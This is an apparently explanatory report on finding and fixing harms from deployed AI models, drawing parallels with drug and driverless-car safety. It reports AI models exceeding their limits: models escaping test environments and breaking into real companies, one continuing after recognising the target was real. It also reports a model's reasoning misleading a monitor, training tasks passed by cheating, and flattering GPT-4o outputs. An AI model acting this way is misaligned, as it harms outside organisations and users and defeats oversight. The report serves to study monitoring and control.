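User reports can supply some of what the logs lack. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from people who have experienced problems with a particular AI system. An administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action, such as a rollback to an earlier model version. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System already works roughly this way.

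Some faults are obvious only to the person affected. Hospitals use AI "scribes" to write up doctors' appointments. A scribe that gets a medication schedule wrong can still produce a fluent, plausible note, but the doctor who was in the room can recognize the mistake. Reports can also cover weeks of use and come from people who never used the model. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone reporting that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The log may contain all of those messages, but it doesn't record the alarm of the person who reported them.

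Informal reports have already helped. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering, and users posted examples of it encouraging people to stop taking their medications. OpenAI had not caught the problem beforehand, and it reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected many people and was easy to turn into a popular post. Around the same time, Reddit users described severe mental health crises that they blamed on ChatGPT, but OpenAI took no comparably decisive public action. Those cases were probably harder to fix, and Dai and colleagues suspect that the response was also weaker because readers saw them as individual stories.

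A formal reporting system would collect complaints that are less visible, but it would still depend on people knowing about it and bothering to use it. Under-reporting could be as severe as it is for medicines. Some people might also file false reports to manipulate the results.

A developer can partly make up for this by using a single report to search for similar cases. If the doctors in the bromide case had been able to send OpenAI the conversation, OpenAI could have looked for similar answers, counted the accounts that received them and warned their owners. An independent organization with the same report could not do this without OpenAI's help, because it would have little beyond what the doctors had sent.

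## How a harm in the logs gets noticed and acted on

A usage log helps nobody until someone reads it, so developers narrow it down with a series of filters, each slower and more careful than the last. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works when the company looks for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence:

1. Software flags a conversation. Some of the tools are simple, such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Others are classifiers and reasoning models that judge what the text means.
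2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and dismisses it, finds a breach of the rules or passes it on.
3. Investigators study a small number of serious cases in more depth, using set criteria and sometimes advice from mental health experts.
4. The company decides what to do. It bans users who break its rules on violence, but it tells the police only when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to other people.
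5. Staff carry out the decision, for example by closing the account, looking for the user's other accounts and contacting the police.

All five links in this chain have to work, whereas layered safeguards need only one working layer. If each link handled 90% of real threats correctly, independently of the others, only 59% of those threats would lead to the right action.

### How the links fail

Monitoring software finds only what people set it to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when ChatGPT was offering to help some users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how widespread the problem was.

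Reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company used automated monitors to find training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. A person had to rule on each flagged task. By spring 2026, flawed tasks were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left the flawed tasks in training for longer. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and put those back only after someone had fixed them.

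People may notice something odd without understanding it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, a team at the company saw as early as May 2026 that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving one another messages on an improvised board, but nobody understood what this meant. OpenAI later rebuilt a service that the agents had crashed, which happened to wipe the board. The agents eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems.

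Outsiders can't always tell which step failed when an alert doesn't arrive. OpenAI says it may notify parents when both its software and its reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts about those conversations. The software may have missed the messages, a reviewer may have dismissed them, or the alerts may never have gone out. OpenAI could find out from its own records, which the testers could not check.

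### Three intrusions in Anthropic's test logs

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how one harm was noticed in its logs and acted on. The logs came from the company's own tests, not customer traffic. Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it hacking exercises in which it must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

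On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching for similar incidents in its transcripts, which are stored records of what a model wrote and did during a run. It halted all its hacking tests the same day. The review covered 141,006 runs, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations.

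Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four it recognized that the company's systems were real, and it kept going.
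- Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a third company, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

The safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all this, but the company had left them off to measure what the models could do without them. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but not these runs. It generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had gone unread for about three months.

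Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. By July 30 it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A system based on voluntary reports would have received no report from either. The public site where Mythos 5 had posted its software automatically removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

### A fourth intrusion and a much larger search

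In its July review, Anthropic chose which transcripts to read by having an AI agent find runs in which a model might have reached the internet, but the agent missed some. Staff found the missed runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator preparing its own investigation. They included a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, whose record had gone unread for about seven months.

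Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed all of those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

People could not have done the second stage by hand. At one minute each, reading 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Some would need far more than a minute, since the runs that led to the four intrusions each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

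The search could have missed incidents at either stage. Claude never saw transcripts that had none of the signs the first scan looked for, and it could have misjudged some of those it did see. Finding all four known incidents is a good sign, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

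Even so, no drug regulator could run a search like this, because its files contain only what somebody reported. But the January intrusion had been in the logs for six months before a competitor's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search them, and Anthropic needed another month to find it.

Anthropic took longer to understand the transcripts than to find them. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The company then replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly continued when there were clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's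 beliefs based on what Claude had written.

### Would newer monitors have caught them?

Anthropic tested several monitors against the incidents. Its detailed analysis covers only the first three, which it calls the main ones.

| Monitor | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Block a dangerous action before it runs | Catch these behaviors reliably |
| Hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model | Screen requests and answers for prohibited hacking | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
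| "Auto mode" classifiers, used in products such as Claude Code | Block dangerous actions by a model working on its own | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New offline monitors | Read the model's written reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor, but caught the others |

These results are encouraging, but they come from cases Anthropic already knew about, and it introduced some of the monitors in response to those cases. The results are weaker evidence about a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

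The live monitors also change the order of the chain by acting before a person judges the case. When one of them detects a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes sense for a test, because a false alarm only spoils one run. But a developer can't call the police about a user before a person has judged the case.

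### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. Police said she had also injured about 25 people.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's scans for misuse, including possible support for violence, detected the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account. Its staff debated whether to tell the police and decided against it, and the company later said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI also missed a second account she held.

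The software raised a flag and people looked at it. The process failed at the decision and again at enforcement, because a ban is supposed to cover all of a user's accounts and this one did not.

A ban works well when the danger lies in what the model might tell someone. In this case the user herself was the danger, and closing her account did not stop her. It also kept OpenAI from seeing what she might say next, except through the account it had missed. This limits which harms a developer can correct from its servers, because changing the model may not make a dangerous person any less dangerous.

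British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. That may be true, but it is hard to establish, because the police would have had to judge the threat serious eight months in advance and then find a lawful way to act on it. But the case for a referral doesn't depend on certainty. The police could have combined the conversations with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI couldn't do.

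In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The family of a badly injured girl has sued OpenAI for negligence.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI set up a direct channel to the police after Canadian officials summoned its safety team and warned of regulation. The criteria it published in April allow a referral even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means and a time, since people planning violence may not tell a chatbot these details. OpenAI also says ChatGPT is now better at recognizing warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation.

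Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). These measures give OpenAI options between ignoring a user and calling the police.

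In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, no count of arrests, and no number of users or conversations behind the total. The figure has the same weakness as a count of spontaneous reports about a drug, because an increase next quarter could mean more threats, more users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

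OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom authorities released on August 13 after 54 days in custody. He was therefore arrested around June 20, before the third quarter began, so his case cannot be one of the 200. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

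Reports of child exploitation show how much the decision step matters. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or roughly 300 times the number of violence referrals. The two harms occur at different rates, so the gap doesn't measure neglect. But the law requires companies to report child exploitation material, and software can match known images to a list, whereas somebody has to decide whether a user who threatens violence means it.

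### Too much for reviewers to read

People have to make those decisions, and OpenAI seems to have few people doing so. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up" with the disturbing ones.

OpenAI's own descriptions are consistent with a small operation. *Helping people when they need it most* describes "a small team" that reviews the conversations of users who may be planning to hurt others and can ban those users. According to the company's April account, software narrows down the cases, reviewers dismiss the harmless ones, and only a limited subset gets a full investigation. OpenAI says it aims to ban people immediately once it has confirmed an offense, but the account doesn't give the number of reviewers or how long a flagged conversation waits before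 one of them opens it.

That wait can grow quickly. In an invented example, software flags 1,000 conversations a day and reviewers can read 800. After 30 days, 6,000 conversations are waiting. If the team reads them in order, a newly flagged conversation will wait more than a week, too late to help prevent an attack planned for the next day.

A developer can shorten the queue of flagged cases by hiring more reviewers or by raising the threshold for flags, though a higher threshold misses more real threats. It can also put the most alarming cases first, but that helps only if the software ranks them well, and a user who says little about their plans may rank low. Lowering the threshold after a tragedy makes the queue longer, and most of the extra cases will probably be false alarms because real plots are rare.

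Using another AI model as the second reader, as Anthropic did with its 9.2 million transcripts, removes much of the queue. This suits a search for past intrusions, where staff have time to check the few results. A police referral still needs a person to take responsibility for it.

### The privacy objection to more referrals

A referral can have serious consequences for the person referred, so Tumbler Ridge alone doesn't show that OpenAI should refer far more people. In the Brazilian case, a 36-year-old farmer was accused of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. After his release, the farmer had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son.

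If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could change how a violent message should be read, for example if the model had been encouraging a piece of fiction, or had tried to talk the user down and failed. A full log entry would contain both sides, so a developer could close this gap by sending the whole exchange.

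Making more referrals also means reading more private conversations, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. Users may not expect anyone to read them. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT conversations, some with sensitive personal details, to help improve OpenAI's models. Hundreds of contractors reportedly do this work (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Their job is separate from the search for threats, but the difference may not matter much to a user who has confided in a chatbot. Some people would respond by saying less, including people in distress who might otherwise have received a crisis number.

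In a July 2025 interview quoted by Smith (2025), Altman said conversations with AI should have "the same concept of privacy" as those with a therapist. He was talking about courts forcing OpenAI to hand over chats in lawsuits, not about threats to kill. In many places, therapists may or must break confidence when a patient poses a serious danger to someone else, so the comparison leaves room for some referrals. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what they meant, while an OpenAI reviewer has only the text, from a stranger who may be joking, writing a novel or describing an intrusive thought.

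This is a good argument for keeping the threshold for police referrals high and using milder measures below it. One is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults can choose in advance a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may notify if its software and reviewers detect a serious concern. This is sensible for someone who worries about their own state of mind, but a person planning an attack is unlikely to sign up.

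## Measuring how often harm happens when every use is counted

Dividing a count of harms by the amount of use behind it gives an incidence rate:

**Incidence rate = new events ÷ exposure**

Exposure can be people, doses, miles, messages or time, depending on the harm.

A count of harms cannot rank two products unless we also know how much each is used, as driverless cars show. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, searched reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024 for those serious enough that a human driver would probably have told the police. It found 89 involving Waymo's cars, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving Zoox's. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the three crash rates can't be compared. Cruise's cars crashed more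 than twice as often per mile as Waymo's if they drove a quarter as far, but less often if they drove just as far.

Lawsuits can distort the count for medicines, and De also lists media attention, how long a drug has been on sale and how well its manufacturer looks for problems. He warns that the FDA's reports are a poor basis for comparing drugs of the same class.

The developer of a hosted model already has the exposure data on its own servers, but it still has to find the harms and work out how many would have happened without the model.

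### ChatGPT users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis. The numbers of people in the last column are based on a figure from Platformer, a technology newsletter, which put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
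|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows don't add up to a total.

OpenAI has since reported growth in ChatGPT's weekly users, to more than 900 million in February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*) and more than one billion in September 2026 (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*). At the 2025 rates, a billion users would include 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the February update gave no new rates, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

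These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these users were probably in distress before they opened the app, and some answers may have helped them.

A first step towards measuring harm would be to find the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut that share by 65% to 80%, but didn't publish the share itself. If ChatGPT answered 1% of the 1.2 million potentially suicidal users badly, that would be 12,000 people a week, and at 10% it would be 120,000. The share can't be worked out from OpenAI's test scores, because OpenAI deliberately chose unusually hard conversations for the tests.

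People also disagree about what counts as a bad answer. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Estimates like these depend on classifiers, which make mistakes. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

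Suppose that 0.15% of users really do show signs of suicidal planning, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. (The two accuracy figures are invented.) Among a million users:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Doesn't show them | 999 | 997,501 | 998,500 |
| Total | 2,349 | 997,651 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.235% of users, more than 50% above the true rate, and only about 57% of the flags are right. False alarms make up so many of the flags because the false alarm rate of one in a thousand applies to almost everybody, while the 90% detection rate applies to very few people.

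An analyst who knows the classifier's accuracy can undo the error. The flagged share is made up of real cases and false alarms:

**flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true share gives:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Here that is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00135 ÷ 0.899, which brings back 0.15%.

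The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and for a rare event, errors in specificity matter far more. An analyst who wrongly believes that the sensitivity is 80% gets 0.17%, which is not far off, but one who wrongly believes that the specificity is 99.8% gets 0.04%.

A better way to correct for false alarms is to read a sample of the flagged conversations. A sample of a thousand would show that about 57% are real, give or take three percentage points. Multiplying 0.235% by 57% and dividing by the sensitivity also gives about 0.15%, without requiring the specificity. Missed cases are harder to estimate by sampling because, in this example, there is only one among every 6,650 or so unflagged users, so a reviewer who checked a thousand of them would most likely find none.

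OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. But it published neither accuracy figure for its classifiers and didn't say whether it had corrected the 0.15%. The estimate is good evidence that the number of people is very large, but weak evidence about whether it is, say, one million or two.

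Trends are even easier to misread. If an updated classifier's specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, the flagged share would rise from 0.235% to 0.335%. That would look like a 43% increase in suicidal users, even though nothing about the users had changed.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Even an accurate rate of harm is hard to judge without a comparison. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million driverless miles, while human drivers in the same places have 3.77. Over the 271.3 million miles they had driven without a human driver by June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had at that rate, or about 841 fewer.

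Most of the work went into estimating the crash rate for human drivers. Waymo's researchers took police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the areas where its taxis run, kept only passenger vehicles, and left out freeways. They then gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than San Francisco drivers, but the reduction would be 66% if they were compared with Phoenix drivers.

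The researchers also raised the human rate because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. This adjustment favors Waymo, and the 32% estimate is national, so it may not fit these cities. But even without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

A careless choice of unit can make a driverless car look more dangerous than it is. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but two crashed cars. A driverless car that goes 100 miles and then hits somebody has one crash in 100 miles. Counting crashes per mile makes the driverless car look twice as dangerous, although each driver crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own cars.

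IIHS reached a similar answer in a separate analysis. Using about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, it found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. It had to rely on Waymo's mileage data, but its own researchers decided which crashes counted. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average human driver on the same kinds of road. That average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the result does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

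### The 2021 vaccine pause

Drug safety has also come close to counting every use. In spring 2021 the US government was counting COVID-19 vaccine doses as people received them, so analysts could divide spontaneous reports of harm by the number of doses given.

In the trial of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, 21,895 people received it, and researchers had followed participants for a median of eight weeks when the FDA authorized it (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022, *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*). One recipient developed a clot in a vein that drains the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. The combination is odd because people who are short of platelets usually bleed. A single case could not show whether the vaccine was the cause.

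By April 12, about six weeks after vaccinations began, the national reporting system had received reports of six such cases, all in women aged 18 to 48. The next day the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA recommended a pause, as Schuchat and Marks (2021) announced in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*.

Six cases in 6.86 million doses is 0.87 per million. To judge whether that was too many, Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, made two comparisons:

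- **With other vaccines.** Americans had received about 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, with no reported case of a brain-vein clot and low platelets. At Johnson & Johnson's rate there would have been about 160.
- **With chance.** About 1.4 million of the Johnson & Johnson doses had gone to women aged 20 to 50. From the usual frequency of brain-vein clots, he expected between 0.4 and 1.6 cases in that group over the period at risk. Six cases is about 4 to 15 times as many, and even that understates the excess, because the usual frequency includes clots without low platelets.

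By April 21 there were 15 confirmed cases in 7.98 million doses, under a definition that also included clots elsewhere in the body. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, broke the rate down by age and sex, which showed differences that an overall average would have hidden. There were 11.8 cases per million doses among women in their thirties and 0.9 among women aged 50 and over, and none were reported in men.

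Rates also let the CDC's advisers weigh the risk against the benefit. For every million women under 50 who got the vaccine, they expected it to prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19 over a month, against seven cases of the clotting syndrome. For older women they expected it to prevent 394 deaths, against one case. On April 23 they voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination, and the FDA added a warning.

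The first rate was too low. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, or 3.23 per million doses, including nine deaths. The wider definition explains part of the increase, and doctors who had heard about the pause were probably more likely to recognize the syndrome. The FDA concluded that the vaccine caused the syndrome, and in May 2022 restricted its use mainly to people who could not get or would not accept another vaccine.

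The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses linked medical records, contributed little at first because it was too small. By mid-April it covered about 113,000 doses of this vaccine and had no cases. At the later rate of 3.23 per million, the expected number was about 0.4. Voluntary reports combined with a count of doses revealed the harm because they covered more people, even though the Datalink had better records.

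### A comparison group for a chatbot

The clotting syndrome stood out because it is otherwise very rare. De notes that spontaneous reports work well for events with a low background rate and badly for common ones. The harms people most fear from chatbots are mostly ones that are already common without them.

Suicide is the clearest example. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's billion weekly users died by suicide at the world's average rate, almost 90,000 of them would do so each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised that number by 1%, about 900 more people would die. Neither that increase nor an equal reduction could be detected in the total, because nobody knows the expected number for these users to within 1%.

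It's also unclear what a chatbot conversation replaces. A Waymo ride mostly replaces a ride with a human driver. Someone who tells ChatGPT about their despair might otherwise have called a friend, searched the internet or talked to nobody.

One option is to compare heavy users with light ones. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a study by an MIT lab and OpenAI that had troubling findings about heavy users, though some people at OpenAI considered it too small and not rigorously designed. Cause and effect would be hard to separate even in a large study of this type, because loneliness can lead people to use a chatbot more.

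Vaccine researchers reduce this problem by choosing a better comparison group. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* describes a study of health records that matched 762,517 people who received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with about 2.9 million similar people who received Pfizer's. The researchers also used negative controls, outcomes that the vaccines shouldn't affect. If broken ankles, for example, were more common in one group, the groups must differ in a way the matching missed. A similar study could match one chatbot's users with another's, but it would need health records for both groups, which developers don't have.

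Random assignment avoids the need for matching, and the developer of a hosted model can do it more easily than almost anyone. The developer can give a new version to a random half of its users and count signs of distress in both halves with the same classifier. With enough users, even small effects are detectable. If each half had ten million users and a rate of 0.15%, there would be about 15,000 cases in each. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 170, so a 5% increase, or 750 cases, would stand out. This comparison would show which version is safer for users, but finding out whether either is safer than no chatbot requires a trial in which some people stop using AI, like the one that measured loneliness.

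The nonprofit Transluce standardized the users instead. In an evaluation published in August 2026, it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide. Because the simulated users can be the same for every model, differences in the answers come from the models rather than their users. Like a crash test, the evaluation can rank products by how they respond, but it can't measure how often people are harmed because its users are simulated.

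### What blurs an AI denominator

A log counts requests exactly, but the number of people or tasks is usually of more interest. Estimating that number from requests brings back some of the uncertainty that the log was supposed to remove.

Logs count accounts rather than people, which can make the measured rate of harm too high or too low. If one person in a family of four that shares an account is suicidal, the log shows one account in crisis out of one, although only one person in four is. Someone with two accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge suspect had, can make the rate too low, because the second account adds to the denominator without adding a person.

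A model's developer can see almost nothing about who uses the apps built on it. A company that makes a homework helper may send every child's question through a single business account. The model's developer can count the questions, but 10,000 questions could come from 10,000 children who asked once or from 100 who asked 100 times each. If five of the questions mention self-harm, the developer can't tell whether they came from five children or one.

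The measured rate of harm also depends on whether we count users or messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users but in 0.01% of messages. Both figures can be right because people in a crisis also ask about ordinary things like recipes and homework. If these users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages showed the signs. Counting users is better for estimating how many people may need help. Checking messages one at a time can also miss some of these people, because OpenAI has found that signs of risk can be spread over several messages that each look ordinary.

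The length of the period also matters. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, 0.15% would be affected over a year. If each week's 0.15% were a new random sample of users, about 7.5% would be. The actual yearly share is somewhere between the two, but it can't be calculated from the weekly figure alone.

For models that work as agents, the natural unit for measuring harm is the task. Suppose an agent deletes something it shouldn't in one task out of 100, and each task takes 1,000 requests to the model. That is one harmful deletion per 100,000 requests. If the next version takes 2,000 requests per task and makes the same mistake in as many tasks, its rate per request halves even though customers lose just as many files.

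## Patching and rolling back a hosted model

Once a developer has found a fault and estimated how often it does harm, it has to fix it. There are about five kinds of fix, listed here roughly from fastest to slowest:

| Fix | What it changes | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Text that the model receives with every message | Minutes to hours |
| New or revised classifier | Which requests and answers get through | Quick if staff only rewrite a policy, slower if they have to retrain the classifier |
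| Routing | Which model answers a risky message | Quick if the routing system exists, weeks to build one |
| Rollback | The whole model version, for everyone | About a day in the best-documented case |
| Retraining | The numbers inside the model | Days to months, including tests |

Instructions are ordinary text, so an employee can write a new one in minutes. But the fault stays in the model, which may not always follow the instruction. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The habit had spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to suppress the goblin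 references when that model works in Codex, its coding tool.

How fast a developer can change a classifier depends on its type. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples, so adding a rule means retraining it. A newer type is a reasoning model that reads a written policy along with each message. Staff can change its rules by editing the policy. However, safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches, and conventional classifiers with enough examples can still be more accurate.

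A bad classifier update can also block large numbers of harmless requests at once. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) recommends running a new version in "shadow" beside the old one. The new version scores real traffic but blocks nothing, so staff can count its false alarms before letting it block requests.

With routing, the developer sends risky messages to a model that handles them better. OpenAI announced on September 2, 2025 that it would soon do this for conversations with signs of acute distress, and by September 28 it was testing the system. Users of GPT-4o reacted strongly to having some of their messages sent to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that ChatGPT switched models one message at a time and only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025).

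A rollback can undo whatever the latest update broke, but it can't remove a fault that every earlier version has. Fixing such a fault may require retraining, in which the developer rewards better answers or trains the model on examples of them. Researchers are trying to reduce the computing time this takes. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), training a small add-on took about 1.7 hours of graphics-chip time, compared with 96 hours for a fuller retraining. The developer still has to test the patched model.

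If the model works as an agent, the best fix may be to change something other than the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tool permissions, stored memories and data sources among the things a developer may need to change. For example, if an agent keeps deleting the wrong files, the developer can limit the damage by removing its permission to delete.

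### The same repairs in medicine

The closest drug safety equivalent to giving a hosted model new instructions is changing a drug's label. But a label helps only if someone reads it, whereas the model receives its new instructions even if the user doesn't know anything has changed.

Regulators can also lower the dose. In January 2011 the FDA asked manufacturers of prescription painkillers to limit acetaminophen, which damages the liver in overdose, to 325 milligrams per pill. It gave them three years, and some pills over the limit were still on sale after the deadline.

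Reformulating a drug is the closest equivalent to retraining a model. Purdue Pharma began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and replaced it in 2010 with a tablet that was harder to crush and inject. Some people who had misused the old tablets switched to heroin, so a repair that works as intended can still move the harm elsewhere.

These repairs are slow partly because a regulator reviews the evidence for them. A developer can, on its own judgment, change a model used by hundreds of millions of people, so it can also introduce a fault very quickly.

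### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did this with the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users.
- **Friday, April 25:** The release was complete.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm.
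- **Monday, April 28:** It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

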